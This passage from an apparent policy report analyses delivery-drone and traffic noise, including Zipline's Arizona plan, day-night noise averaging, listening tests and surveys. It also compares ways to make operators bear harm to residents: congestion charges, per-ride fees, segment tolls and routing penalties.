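A Manna customer in Dublin said food arrived faster and hotter than by car or bicycle. Chris Van Assche, a plumber in Hazel Park with two small children, told Tisch that there had been far fewer delivery trucks on the street since the drones came. No traffic count supports this, but if it is true, residents along the street benefit. Zipline, another drone company, says its service can help people who can't safely go out because of illness or dangerous conditions, according to Axios.

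The environmental benefit depends on what the drone replaces. Juan Zhang, who studies supply chains, told Inside Climate News that drones could cut emissions by up to 90% compared with only trucks. But Zhang said trucks are probably better if customers will wait for a week's orders to accumulate, because one truck can carry many packages. Drones look better when they replace a separate car trip for a few ingredients.

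Most of these benefits don't depend on the exact path a drone takes. A city can therefore support the service and still object to the corridor, which is roughly Richardson's position.

### Zipline's plan for Arizona

Zipline wants FAA approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day in Arizona, half in the Phoenix area and half around Tucson. *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* (Walsh, 2026) describes the FAA's draft environmental assessment. Each area would have up to 65 charging stations and 1,300 pickup points. Each delivery would take three flights, from a charging station to a pickup point, then to the customer, then back to a charging station, for a total of up to 390,000 flights a day. The drones would cruise at about 330 feet, higher than Amazon's drones in Richardson.

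Using many sites spreads the flights out, but each site would still be busy. At full capacity, an average charging station would handle 1,000 deliveries a day, or 2,000 passes nearby, compared with about 300 at the Richardson depot. According to the assessment, 5% of flights would take place between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. That would be 100 passes a night at the average station, or one every five and a half minutes.

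These figures are upper limits. Amazon had approval for 1,000 deliveries a day in Richardson, several times what it flew. Still, the Arizona plan is much larger than earlier ones. The FAA (2025) reviewed a Zipline proposal for Dallas–Fort Worth that covered up to 75 sites with 400 flights a day each, or 30,000 a day in total.

The FAA found that noise in Arizona would stay below its threshold for a significant impact if charging stations and pickup points are far enough from homes and other noise-sensitive places. Those distances protect people next to the sites but don't limit how many drones follow the same path farther away. The FAA's draft national review of drone delivery also did not examine individual neighborhoods or flight paths, because nobody yet knew where the depots would be, according to DroneLife (2025). Fifteen states are suing the agency over an environmental review they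 consider inadequate, as Aviation Week reports in *Fifteen States Sue FAA Over Delivery Drones Environmental Review*.

In October 2026, Zipline announced flight software that reduces modeled sound exposure by 68%, according to DroneLife's *drone noise* (2026). If the 68% refers to sound energy per flight, roughly tripling the number of flights would cancel the reduction. The public can still comment on the Arizona proposal because the FAA has extended the original December 7 deadline, according to Brean's *Comment period extended for Tucson delivery drone proposal* (2026).

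## What listening tests and surveys show about drone noise

The FAA expects noise from Zipline's Arizona flights to stay below its threshold for a significant impact, yet people in Richardson complain about drones that pass every few minutes. The FAA averages sound over the whole day, so noise can stay below the threshold even when individual flights bother residents.

### How repeated flights add up

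US aviation reviews use the *day-night average sound level* (DNL), a 24-hour average of sound energy in decibels with a 10-decibel penalty for noise between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The calculation starts with the *sound exposure level* (SEL) of one flight, which is the level the flight would have if all its sound energy arrived in one second. A drone that makes a steady 60 dB for ten seconds has an SEL of 70 dB.

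Ten times the sound energy adds 10 dB, so *N* identical flights add 10 log<sub>10</sub>(*N*) to the level of one. A day has 86,400 seconds, and spreading the energy over all of them subtracts 10 log<sub>10</sub>(86,400), or 49.4. For daytime flights,

DNL = SEL + 10 log<sub>10</sub>(*N*) − 49.4.

In College Station, Amazon wanted to go from 200 flights a day to 469. If every flight passed over the same house with an SEL of 70 dB, the averages would be:

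- 200 flights: 70 + 23.0 − 49.4 = 43.6 dB
- 469 flights: 70 + 26.7 − 49.4 = 47.3 dB

Both levels are far below the 65 dB used in US aviation reviews. People in a house near the depot would hear each drone leave and return, but this adds only 3 dB. Noise at the house would reach 65 dB only with about 27,000 passes a day, or one every two seconds from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m.

Deliveries are much louder than flights overhead. DroneXL (2026) reports that an FAA filing for Amazon's current drone, the MK30, gives 63.7 dB in cruise and 92.1 dB at 25 feet from a delivery, when the drone hovers about 13 feet above the ground. If the delivery figure is an SEL, one delivery a day produces a DNL of 42.7 dB at that spot, nearly as much as the 200 flights in the example. A regular customer's next-door neighbor could therefore get more sound energy from the deliveries than from drones passing overhead.

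The averaging period also affects the reported noise level. A noise report in an FAA review of the MK30 gives results as an annual DNL, which includes days without flights. Amazon's earlier drones in College Station made up to 200 deliveries a day on up to 260 days a year, according to the FAA (2024). Averaging over 365 days instead of 260 lowers the result by 1.5 dB, although residents still heard up to 200 flights on each flying day.

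### A low average with a drone every two minutes

Amazon planned to run the College Station flights between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., according to FLYING's *Texans Push Back on Amazon’s Proposed Drone Delivery Expansion*. Spaced evenly over those 15 hours, 469 flights would mean one every 1.9 minutes. If each is audible for ten seconds, drones can be heard for 78 minutes a day. The daily average stays low because it also includes the 22 hours and 42 minutes without drone noise.

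The average is also the same, 43.6 dB, whether there are 200 flights at an SEL of 70 dB, 20 at 80 dB or two at 90 dB. Someone reading in the garden might tolerate two loud interruptions more easily than 200 quieter ones.

Event counts keep this information. One common measure, N65, is the number of flights that peak above 65 dB. But the count can change sharply with the cutoff. If 200 drone flights each peak at 60 dB, N65 is zero and N55 is 200. A daily count also doesn't show how the flights are spaced, so a useful record would include the number in the busiest hour.

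In *Noise from drones*, a report for a network of European environment agencies, Peeters and Schwanen (2024) warn that noise levels averaged over time may not represent drone noise well. They suggest measuring the character of the sound, such as how much it whines, or adding a penalty for it.

Aircraft noise can annoy people at levels below 65 dB. AEF's *Clear and irrefutable evidence of harm* (2026), a campaign group's response to the results of a UK government survey, reports that 10% of people were highly annoyed by aircraft noise at an average of 43 dB over the 16-hour day. In the previous survey, the level at which 10% were highly annoyed was 54 dB. The 200 flights in the example average 45.4 dB over 16 hours, but the survey covered conventional aircraft, so its results can't be used to predict how many people drones would annoy.

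Flying reported that the FAA received about 150 negative comments on Amazon's College Station plan but found no increased environmental risk. The agency's draft national review assessed up to 1,150 deliveries a day from each depot, according to Autonomy Global's *Drone Delivery's Blind Spot*. Even if all those drones flew out and back over one house, with each pass producing a sound exposure level (SEL) of 70 dB, the day-night average sound level (DNL) would be only about 54 dB.

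### Drones compared with cars and trucks

NASA tested whether people find drones more annoying than road vehicles that produce the same sound energy. In *Initial Investigation into the Psychoacoustic Properties of Small Unmanned Aerial System Noise*, Christian and Cabell report that 38 people rated 103 sounds in a small auditorium in February 2017. The sounds included recordings of four drone models, a car, a utility van and two kinds of delivery truck. Few participants recognized the drone sounds as drones.

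The researchers plotted average annoyance against SEL and fitted two parallel lines, one for 46 drone sounds and one for 20 road vehicle sounds. The lines were 5.6 dB apart (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.2), so a drone at 60 dB was about as annoying as a road vehicle at 65.6 dB.

This gap may come from how long the sounds lasted. The road vehicles all passed about 10 metres away at 10 metres per second, while most of the drones were farther away or slower. Participants often said that sounds that seemed to linger annoyed them more. Christian and Cabell think duration could explain the whole gap, in which case flying faster might reduce annoyance more than changing the tone of the rotors.

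Later tests all found drones more annoying than road traffic, but by different amounts. In *The Effects of Emerging Technology Aviation Noise* (2025), the UK Civil Aviation Authority summarizes a test in which Green and Torija played 40 people the sounds of six types of drone and of other vehicles. The drones had to be 13.2 dB quieter than road traffic, measured by sound exposure level (SEL), to be equally annoying. They were about as annoying as airplanes and helicopters at the same SEL.

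When Aalmoes and Sieben played 21 people flyovers at the same peak level, participants found a 15-kilogram drone less annoying than a Boeing 737. The airliner probably had more total sound energy, because airliners usually take longer to pass. Annoyance also varied a lot between drones. In Green and Torija's test, the median share of people highly annoyed by a drone sound was 13.4%, but the share reached 73% for some drones.

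### Height, speed and hovering

Flying at 100 metres instead of 20 lowers a drone's peak noise level by about 14 dB, but the drone stays within earshot about five times as long, which adds back 7 dB of sound energy. In the NASA test, one drone's SEL fell by roughly 8 dB between these heights, but average annoyance did not change significantly.

With only 38 participants, the NASA test could have missed a modest benefit. Woodcock and colleagues tested 703 people with simulated flights at 60, 90 and 120 metres. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, annoyance at 120 metres differed significantly from annoyance at both lower heights, and was presumably less. The results also depended on the background sound, and participants who were told that the drones were for medical deliveries were less annoyed than those who heard the same sounds without an explanation.

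Kawai and colleagues played 36 people recordings of two drones flying at 6, 20 and 80 metres. At the same sound exposure level (SEL), slow passes were more annoying than fast ones, and the difference was largest at 80 metres. An operator that flies higher to reduce noise could therefore lose some of the benefit if it also flies slower. The smaller drone was more annoying than the larger one at the same SEL, so a lighter drone is not necessarily less annoying.

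Take-offs and landings were more annoying than passing flights at the same sound exposure level (SEL). The Civil Aviation Authority's *The Effects of Emerging Technology Aviation Noise on Humans* (2024) summarizes another test, in which Green and colleagues played 30 people simulations of drone noise as heard outdoors and indoors. Landing was the most annoying operation in every listening position, and flying past was the least. Closing the window made the noise less annoying indoors. A better route does little to reduce this noise, because every delivery needs a take-off and a landing.

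### What laboratory sounds leave out

Participants in these listening tests hear drones for an hour or two. They don't live with the noise for a month, or hear it while trying to sleep, work or put a baby to bed. Some recordings in a test by Lotinga and colleagues contained as many as nine flights, but all within 75 seconds.

Laboratory tests could underestimate annoyance from drone noise, since people may get more annoyed as the flights continue. They could also overestimate it, because participants are listening for the sounds and have nothing else to do, while people at home may stop noticing some of them. A single session can't show which effect is stronger. Sound recordings also leave out people's worries about drones carrying cameras or crashing.

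It is also unclear whether city residents would mind drones less than people in quieter places. Lotinga and colleagues found that people noticed drones more in a quiet park than on a busy street, even after allowing for the difference in sound levels. But when NASA played 67 simulated air-taxi sounds to 359 people in 2025, those from busier urban areas were more annoyed than those from quieter suburbs, according to AVweb's *NASA Study Finds Urban Residents More Sensitive To Air Taxi Noise*. Participants didn't hear their usual background noise, according to eVTOL Insights' *NASA investigates how people respond to electric air taxi noise*. Traffic may cover up the sound of a drone, but people who live beside it may also have less patience for another source of noise.

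### A survey about drone depots

In early 2024, 1,023 Americans answered an online survey about where drone depots should go. Ison (2025), in *Land Use Guidelines for Drone Hubs in the U.S*, reports that 97.9% wanted cities to ban depots near sensitive areas.

The wording probably produced much of this agreement. The question described the areas as sensitive to safety and noise, and gave residential neighborhoods, schools and daycare facilities as examples. It didn't define "near" or mention any drawback of a ban, such as slower deliveries. Respondents who opposed depots near schools but would accept them near homes couldn't say so.

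Support was much weaker in other answers to the same survey. When respondents chose from a list of measures that would make drones more acceptable, 63.0% picked quieter technology, 53.9% picked keeping flight paths away from sensitive areas, and 31.7% picked zoning or land-use restrictions. About a quarter would accept a depot within half a mile of their home.

The sample doesn't represent the country either. Respondents had signed up to take surveys for small rewards. About 96% were aged 25 to 39, 76% lived in cities, and 89% held a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Older people and people at home all day might well answer differently.

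Some of the results also look unreliable. Rural respondents wanted depots farthest away but accepted more noise than anyone else. Ison reports identical test statistics for two comparisons by type of area, one of general attitudes and one of noise tolerance, and at least one of these figures is probably a copying error.

Survey respondents also said how often drones would have to fly near their homes to become annoying, and these answers are more useful for routing. Assuming that anyone annoyed by a drone every half hour would also be annoyed by one every 15 minutes, the answers add up as follows.

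| Time between flights | Chose this as the annoying frequency | Annoyed at this frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept no flights | 4.6% | |
| 1 hour | 16.3% | 20.9% |
| 30 minutes | 19.4% | 40.3% |
| 15 minutes | 22.8% | 63.0% |
| 10 minutes | 19.1% | 82.1% |
| 5 minutes | 16.7% | 98.8% |

The other 1.2% would accept any frequency. Ison describes one flight every 15 minutes as the most commonly acceptable frequency, but the people who chose it meant that it would annoy them. Respondents were guessing about an imagined situation, and people could tolerate more frequent flights from a quiet drone than from a loud one.

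### Concentrating or spreading the flights

Splitting flights evenly over four paths lowers the average noise level under each path by 10 log<sub>10</sub>(4), or 6 dB. Each flight is just as loud, and more people hear drones.

Suppose a depot sends 200 flights a day over one neighborhood of 500 people, with the flights evenly spaced across 15 hours. The operator could instead use 4 or 16 paths, each over a different neighborhood of the same size. The table applies the survey's answers to these options, again with an SEL of 70 dB.

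| Paths | Time between flights on each | DNL under each | People under a path | People annoyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 minutes | 43.6 dB | 500 | 494 |
| 4 | 18 minutes | 37.6 dB | 2,000 | 805 to 1,261 |
| 16 | 72 minutes | 31.6 dB | 8,000 | 368 to 1,674 |

The ranges are wide because respondents could choose only fixed intervals, so someone who picked 15 minutes might or might not be annoyed by a drone every 18 minutes.

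With four paths, up to 293 people in the original neighborhood stop being annoyed, while at least 604 people elsewhere start. The single path therefore annoys fewer people, but this count doesn't measure how annoyed each person is. A drone every 4.5 minutes could make a garden unusable, while one every 18 minutes may only be a nuisance. With 16 paths, the number of annoyed people could be higher or lower than with one.

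People also differ in what bothers them. Vaughn and Christian played scenarios with different numbers of air-taxi flights to 38 people at NASA and grouped the participants by their responses. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, the largest group seemed to respond more to how loud the flights were than to how many there were. A smaller group was more sensitive to the number of flights than the average participant. Spreading flights would help people in the smaller group most, because it makes drones less frequent but no quieter.

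Changing the height of a route can reduce annoyance more than moving it sideways. Bauer simulated 189 air-taxi flights a day at a site near Munich. Moving the paths away from the town center reduced the share of residents highly annoyed by about 1.2%, while steeper climbs and descents reduced it by more than 6%, according to the Civil Aviation Authority. But the simulation estimated annoyance from average noise levels. If people react to height as they did in the NASA test, steeper flights would help less than the simulation predicts.

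The UK government's proposed *Air Navigation Guidance* (2026) asks for an "appropriate distribution" of noise on the ground. Measurements can show the effects of each distribution, but someone still has to decide whether it is fair for a few people to bear most of the noise.

### Routing software that counts noise

*Urban Soundscape with UAV* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to include noise in drone route planning. The simplest is to ban or penalize flights over places such as hospitals, schools and dense housing. A more detailed method divides the city into cells, gives each cell a noise penalty, and adds up the penalties along every possible route. The most detailed method calculates the noise at each moment of the flight to account for changes in height and speed, but it needs much more computing power.

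A penalty for noise doesn't necessarily spread flights out. Suppose drones can reach their customers by flying over either neighborhood A, with 100 people, or neighborhood B, with 300. Software that minimizes the number of people under each flight will send all 200 daily flights over A. This gives 20,000 person-passes (one person under one flight), compared with 40,000 for an even split.

To share the noise more fairly, the software could give each additional flight over the same people more weight. If it minimizes the sum, across A and B, of the number of residents multiplied by the square of the number of flights, it sends 150 flights over A and 50 over B, for a total of 30,000 person-passes. People in A get some relief, but total exposure rises. The software has to keep track of earlier flights to do this, because a search that treats every trip separately would choose A each time.

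Noise-aware software could also favor busy roads, where traffic masks some of the sound. Kang and colleagues cite a test in which a hovering drone made a street with 70 dB of traffic noise 1.3 times as annoying, but a quieter park up to 6.4 times as annoying. However, favoring busy roads would add flights where people already live with the most noise.

A busy drone corridor can be loud on the ground even when the drones fly high. Kang and colleagues simulated a future route in Shenzhen with drones flying at 100 metres and found noise levels above 65 dB beneath it. They modelled the traffic as a continuous stream, so the result applies to a very busy corridor, not to today's occasional flights.

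Zipline models a 68% reduction in sound exposure from its 2026 flight software. *Sound exposure* normally refers to sound energy, so each flight is probably about 4.9 dB quieter. If the figure instead refers to perceived loudness, the reduction is about 16 dB, by the rule of thumb that a 10 dB drop makes a sound seem half as loud. A listening test could show whether people find the new flights less annoying, especially if the software makes the drones quieter by having them fly higher or more slowly.

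## Charging operators and travellers for the harm

Noise on a residential street costs drivers and operators nothing, so it has no effect on the routes they choose. A government can change that by charging them for the harm, or an operator can decide to count the harm among its own costs. There are four main ways to do this.

| Method | Who bears the cost | Do they control the route? | What it can reduce |
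|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for entering an area | The driver, or the passenger in a taxi or app-based ride | The driver does, but a passenger usually doesn't | Traffic in the area as a whole |
| Fee per ride | Mostly the rider | No | The number of rides |
| Toll per road segment or flight path | The driver or operator | Yes | Delay and resident cost on that segment, if the price includes both |
| Penalty in the operator's own software | The traveler, in time, or the operator, in fuel or battery | The operator does | Any harm the operator decides to count |

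### New York's charge for entering Manhattan

On January 5, 2025, New York became the first US city to charge vehicles for entering its central business district. Car drivers pay $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in the daytime and 75% less at night, and are charged only once a day. Two highways along the edge of the island are exempt. Taxi passengers instead pay 75 cents per trip, and passengers of companies like Uber and Lyft pay $1.50.

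The best evidence on speeds comes from *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026), which used Google Maps data. It compared New York with a weighted combination of other large US cities, much as the Vancouver study did for ride-hailing. The charge raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain fell from 15% in the first four months to 10% after that, probably because some drivers came back once they noticed the roads were faster. Before the charge, cars in the zone averaged 8.2 mph at peak hours, according to an earlier version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025). At that speed, an 11% gain cuts a one-mile drive from 7.3 minutes to 6.6.

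Official figures show a smaller improvement. *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll, reports that weekday speeds in the zone rose by 4% in the first year. But that figure only compares speeds before and after the toll began, so it doesn't account for how they would have changed without it. The two results would agree if speeds would otherwise have fallen by about 6%. That is plausible, because congestion rose in 254 of 290 US cities in 2025 and stayed flat in New York, according to ITS Digest's *INRIX* (2026). SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that a city speed indicator based on yellow taxis has fallen to 6.5 mph, the lowest in the city's open records. Even if traffic in Manhattan is slower than ever, it could still be faster than it would be without the toll.

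About 73,000 fewer vehicles a day entered New York's zone in the first year, a fall of 11% from the MTA's estimate of normal traffic. SparkyData found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% lower than in the same period of 2025. In Singapore, entries fell by about 15% when electronic tolls were introduced in 1998, according to *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026).

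Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, gives a much larger estimate: a 42% fall in traffic on streets in the zone compared with streets just to the north, and a 25% rise on the East River bridges. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Prajapati attributes the rise on the bridges to drivers avoiding the toll, but the bridges lead into the zone, and the MTA reports faster traffic on all four.

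### Traffic outside the zone

Before the charge began, many people expected it to push traffic into other neighborhoods. To test this, Cook and colleagues calculated what share of each road's drivers had also driven through the zone before the charge. If half of a road's drivers had done so and 10% of trips to the zone disappeared, the road would lose 5% of its traffic.

Speeds rose most, by 6.4%, on roads where at least 80% of drivers had also used the zone. Even where fewer than 20% had, speeds on highways and main roads rose by 1% to 1.5%. The researchers found little evidence that other roads had slowed down. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, also found little displacement to areas next to the zone.

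There may be local exceptions. The early version of the Google Maps study found that speeds in the Bronx fell by 2.5% in the first two months. It also cites evidence that Milan's charge increased traffic on roads drivers could use to avoid the center, while London's reduced traffic on the roads leading into the city center.

Faster roads aren't necessarily quieter, and the evidence on how the charge affects residents is weaker. The MTA reports that complaints about vehicle noise fell by 17% in the zone, but it gives no comparison with the rest of the city. It also cites a Cornell study that found 22% less fine-particle pollution there, but Cook and colleagues found no detectable change. Drivers pay the same whichever street they take inside the zone, so the charge gives them no reason to avoid a quiet block.

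### What app-based rides pay

A commuter who pays New York's $9 congestion charge drives in and out, which works out to $4.50 per trip. A ride-hailing passenger pays $1.50 per trip. *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing* (Ostrovsky and Yang, 2025) notes that ride-hailing cars in New York are also empty about half the time, so the $1.50 covers roughly two trips' worth of driving. By this measure, a ride-hailing passenger pays about a sixth of what a commuter pays for the same amount of traffic.

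This comparison overstates the gap. App-based rides in most of Manhattan already carried a $2.75 state surcharge, which brings the total to $4.25 per ride, or about $2.13 per trip's worth of driving. With discounts and night rates, private drivers paid an average of $4.57 per entry in the first month, or $2.29 per trip, though many also paid bridge or tunnel tolls.

Ostrovsky and Yang estimate the effect of a higher fee from studies in which a 1% price rise cuts rides by about 0.6%. With 235,000 app-based rides a day at an average price of $40, a fee of *f* dollars leaves

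235,000 × ((40 + *f*)/40)<sup>−0.6</sup> rides.

The current $1.50 fee removes about 2% of rides, and a $9 fee removes 11%. The current fee's small effect is consistent with SparkyData's figures on vehicles entering the zone. Between 2025 and 2026, weekday entries by private cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and app-based cars rose by 2% and made up more than a third of the total.

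### Chicago's fee per ride

Until January 2020, Chicago charged 72 cents for every ride with a company like Uber or Lyft. It then raised the fee to $3.00 for a weekday daytime ride that started or ended downtown, or $1.25 if the passenger shared the car with strangers. Elsewhere, the fee rose to $1.25 for riding alone and fell to 65 cents for sharing. Taxis were exempt.

*The Effects of Targeted Platform Taxes* (Leccese, 2025) compares the weeks before and after the fee increase with the same weeks a year earlier, because travel always picks up after the winter holidays. Prices rose by more than the fee did, possibly because fewer rides meant lower earnings, so some drivers stopped working and the shortage pushed fares up further. Passengers switched from riding alone to sharing downtown, while both kinds of ride became less common elsewhere. Total rides fell and traffic moved slightly faster,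 mainly downtown.

Collison (2024), in *The Impact of Ride-Sharing Taxes*, also found fewer rides but no change in congestion, measured by taxi speeds. The number of drivers hadn't fallen, so they were probably spending more time on the road without passengers, which a fee per ride doesn't charge for. For example, if 1,000 drivers carry 2,000 passengers an hour and a fee cuts that to 1,900, there are still 1,000 cars on the road if the drivers all keep working.

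The disagreement may be due to timing. Collison's data stop at the end of January 2020, less than four weeks after the fee changed, and Leccese's stop on February 21. Drivers who earn less might take months to quit, so the fee could have reduced traffic more in the long run, but the pandemic made it impossible to tell.

In January 2025, Chicago cut its downtown surcharge for riding alone from $1.75 to $1.50 and extended it to weekends, according to the city's *Transportation Network Provider (TNP) Trip Taxes & Fees*. A year later, it applied the surcharge to a larger area, including a separate zone on the South Side (Axios' *New Uber fees and other Chicago hikes in 2026* (2026) describes the boundaries).

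Even a small fee can raise a lot of money. Chicago expected a 15-cent increase in its ride-hailing tax to bring in $16 million for public transit in 2018, according to Planetizen's *Chicago's Innovative Ride-Hailing Tax Approved* (2017). New York's charge, which covers all vehicles, raised more than $550 million in its first year after costs.

### Fewer rides on the same routes

Suppose an app-based car can reach its destination in 12 minutes on a main road or 11 on a residential street. A $1.50 fee applies either way, so the software still picks the residential street. The fee may persuade the passenger to take a bus, but it doesn't change the route of anyone who still rides.

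Fewer rides can still help residents. In the earlier example, 4,000 cars an hour choose between a highway and a residential shortcut, and 1,000 take the shortcut. If a flat fee removes 400 of the 4,000 cars, or 10%, traffic on the shortcut falls by 20%, to 800 cars, because the shortcut only takes cars that the highway can't carry quickly. But if the shortcut were the faster road when empty, it would start with 3,000 cars and lose only 200, or 7%.

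A flat fee also can't produce the best split between the two roads. When the harm to residents is 30 minutes per car, the best split puts no cars on the shortcut, but the fee leaves 800 there.

Ostrovsky and Yang prefer a fee per mile, about $3.13 for app-based cars at peak hours, because longer trips cause more congestion. This fee would affect route choice, sometimes for the worse. For example, if the main road is 2.4 miles long and the residential street is 2 miles, a fee on actual distance makes the residential street $1.25 cheaper to take.

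### Pricing each road or flight path

A toll on each road segment could make the residential street more expensive than the main road. The ideal toll would change with the time of day, weather, accidents and traffic on nearby roads. Ostrovsky and Yang consider such tolls impractical, because the prices would be hard to calculate and explain to drivers, and the city would have to track every car. New York would also have to change its law, which forbids charging passenger cars more than once a day for entering the zone.

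Drivers wouldn't have to study thousands of prices, because a navigation app can add tolls to travel time when it searches for a route. If many drivers follow the same app, changing one price could quickly move a lot of traffic.

Setting each price may also take less information than it seems. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, studied tolls that depend only on how each road slows down as traffic grows, not on the rest of the network or drivers' destinations. When delays rise linearly with traffic, total travel time at equilibrium with the best such tolls is at worst 2.012 times the lowest possible. The worst case is 2 times for existing tolls that use information about the whole network, and 2.5 times without tolls.

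The same analysis gives a figure of 3 for marginal-cost tolls, which is worse than having no toll. This differs from the earlier result that these tolls produce the best split because the earlier model treats traffic as a continuous flow, while this one counts individual vehicles, which can get stuck at a bad equilibrium. On a fixed network, the problem disappears as the number of vehicles grows, so it matters more for a few drones than for city traffic.

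Tolls for harm to residents can also fail when extra cars do less harm on a street that is already busy. Suppose the first 100 cars an hour on a quiet street do $2 of harm each, and later cars do only 20 cents each because the street is already noisy. Suppose also that 500 drivers an hour would each pay up to 50 cents to use it. If the street is empty, a toll equal to the harm from one more car is $2, so nobody enters. But if all 500 already use the street, the toll is only 20 cents and they keep coming, even though their trips are worth $250 an hour to them in total and do $280 of harm.

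*Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan, 2021) proves that no toll avoids this problem in every case, but that a fixed toll can limit the damage. That toll is the square root of the product of the highest and lowest harm per car. Here it is √(2 × 0.20), or about 63 cents, which keeps all 500 drivers away.

Segment tolls already exist in many US cities, where some highway lanes have tolls that change with traffic. These tolls charge for delay but not for noise, and Cook and colleagues note that the lanes may make the free lanes next to them more crowded.

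Some airports, including Heathrow and Zurich, already charge louder aircraft more to land, which encourages airlines to use quieter ones. But a charge based on the type of aircraft is the same whichever homes the flight passes over. A similar fee for each drone take-off would reward operators for using quieter drones but give them no reason to move flights out of the corridor.

A charge for each home under the flight path would affect which route a drone operator chooses. Suppose the direct path crosses 100 homes and a detour crosses 20. At one cent per home, the charge is $1.00 for the direct path and 20 cents for the detour, so the detour saves the operator money if the extra distance costs less than 80 cents. As with noise penalties in routing software, the charge for a home would have to rise with each flight over it, so that the flights don't all move over the same 20 homes.

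Collecting such a charge may be harder than calculating it. An airport can set conditions for using its runway, but Amazon's drones fly from the company's own warehouse. A city may also lack power over the flights, as Ferndale says it does, so a charge on flight paths might need federal approval.

### Penalties that operators set themselves

An operator can get the same effect without a toll by adding a penalty to its own route search, as Google did for busy segments in its ten-city trial. In the highway example, if every driver uses one app and the app adds *p* minutes to the shortcut's travel time, the two routes balance when

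30 − *y*/200 = 20 + *y*/200 + *p*, so *y* = 1,000 − 100*p*.

Each minute of penalty keeps 100 cars an hour off the residential street. A ten-minute penalty keeps all the cars off, but the highway then takes 30 minutes, while the empty street would take 20.

A rival app could exploit that ten-minute difference by ignoring the penalty. The first drivers to switch would save ten minutes each, and more would follow until 1,000 cars were back on the shortcut. The rival would need only a quarter of the drivers to undo the benefit to residents, and the first company would have lost customers for nothing. A toll doesn't create this problem because drivers pay it whichever app they use.

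Real penalties would probably be much smaller, and many people wouldn't notice a one-minute difference or bother to change apps. Robotaxi and drone companies have less risk of losing customers than navigation apps do, because their customers choose mainly by price and waiting time, and few would leave over a ride that takes 30 seconds longer. These companies would have to pay for the extra distance, but they might avoid a dispute like the one in Richardson or a stricter rule from the city.

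Navigation companies already optimize for things other than speed. Google Maps introduced a default mode that minimizes each driver's own CO₂ emissions, according to the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*. But preliminary research there found that when many drivers do this, total emissions can be higher than if they all took the fastest route, because the cars slow each other down, as with TomTom's eco-friendly option in the Rome simulations. A penalty meant to protect the environment or residents has to include the effects on other people, or it may make things worse.

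With voluntary penalties, the company also decides what a quiet street is worth. It might give more weight to neighborhoods that complain loudly, or set the value just high enough to satisfy the city. An elected council has a better claim to make that decision, and it could publish one set of values for every operator. Rivals could then adopt the same penalty without losing customers to each other, but each would still be tempted to ignore the values if they were voluntary.

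### Is it fair to charge?

Most drivers who pay New York's $9 toll probably don't save enough time to make up for it. If a drive took 36 minutes each way before the toll, the speed gains that Cook and colleagues found would save about 3.4 minutes a day. That saving is worth $9 only to someone who values an hour at about $159 or more. A January 2026 revision of *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* put the figure at $153.

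Drivers as a group still gained at least $14.3 million a week, if an hour is worth $40, because far more people drive outside the zone than into it, and those outside got slightly faster trips without paying the toll. That total excludes the toll revenue, which pays for public transit. Speeds rose by similar amounts in richer and poorer neighborhoods, which contradicts the claim that only rich areas benefit. Low-income drivers get half off after their first ten trips in a month, but a driver with no good alternative to driving can still object to paying $9 a day.

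Uber makes a similar complaint about ride fees. It called a 20-cent fee proposed by Philadelphia's mayor regressive, meaning that it takes a larger share of income from poorer people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Supporters of Chicago's 2020 fee countered this objection by noting that most rides on the poorer South and West sides were shared trips outside downtown, on which the fee would fall by seven cents, as Streetsblog Chicago (2019) explained. But Leccese found that prices rose for all types of ride, so the cut apparently didn't reach the passengers it was meant to help.

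A toll doesn't compensate the people who still live with the traffic, which raises a separate question of fairness. The MTA has set aside $125 million to reduce harm in affected areas, including money to replace polluting refrigeration units on trucks at a Bronx food market. A city could likewise use revenue from a drone corridor to soundproof the homes below it, though this wouldn't reduce the noise in their gardens.

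### Privacy and the price of quiet

Charging by road segment requires a record of where each vehicle went. Ostrovsky and Yang would keep a daily charge for private cars to avoid tracking them, and would use detailed charges only for taxis, app-based cars and delivery vehicles, which companies already track. This protects commuters but not passengers, since a record of a ride can reveal where someone lives or which doctor they see. The company could calculate the bill itself and report only totals, but then the city would need a way to check them.

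The cost to residents is the hardest part to price. Economists often estimate the cost of noise by comparing house prices on loud and quiet streets. If noise lowers prices by 1%, it costs the owner of a $1 million house $10,000 and the owner of a $200,000 house $2,000. Software that used those figures would treat quiet as five times as valuable on the richer street and would tend to send traffic down the poorer one. A city can avoid this by making a political choice to use the same value for every resident instead of the measured values.

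An inaccurate toll can be better than none. Suppose each car on the shortcut in the highway example does residents harm equal to 30 minutes of a driver's time, but the city sets its tolls as if it were 20. The shortcut then carries 500 cars instead of the ideal zero, and the city gets three quarters of the possible benefit. But if the harm is only 10 minutes per car, the untolled split was already the best one, and the same tolls leave drivers and residents together worse off by the equivalent of 2,500 minutes of driver time an hour. A city unsure of the harm could start with a low toll and raise it if measurements on the street support a higher one.

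## Limits on routes, fleets and flights

A city that can't work out the right price for quiet can limit traffic directly by closing a street to through traffic, regulating which routes an app may suggest, capping the number of cars in ride-hailing fleets, or capping the number and hours of drone flights. Closing a street stops all through drivers, including those who know the route without an app, while a rule about suggestions affects only drivers who follow an app. A cap on fleet size reduces the number of cars but doesn't control their routes. A cap on flights doesn't control routes either, unless it applies to each flight path.

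### Leonia, New Jersey

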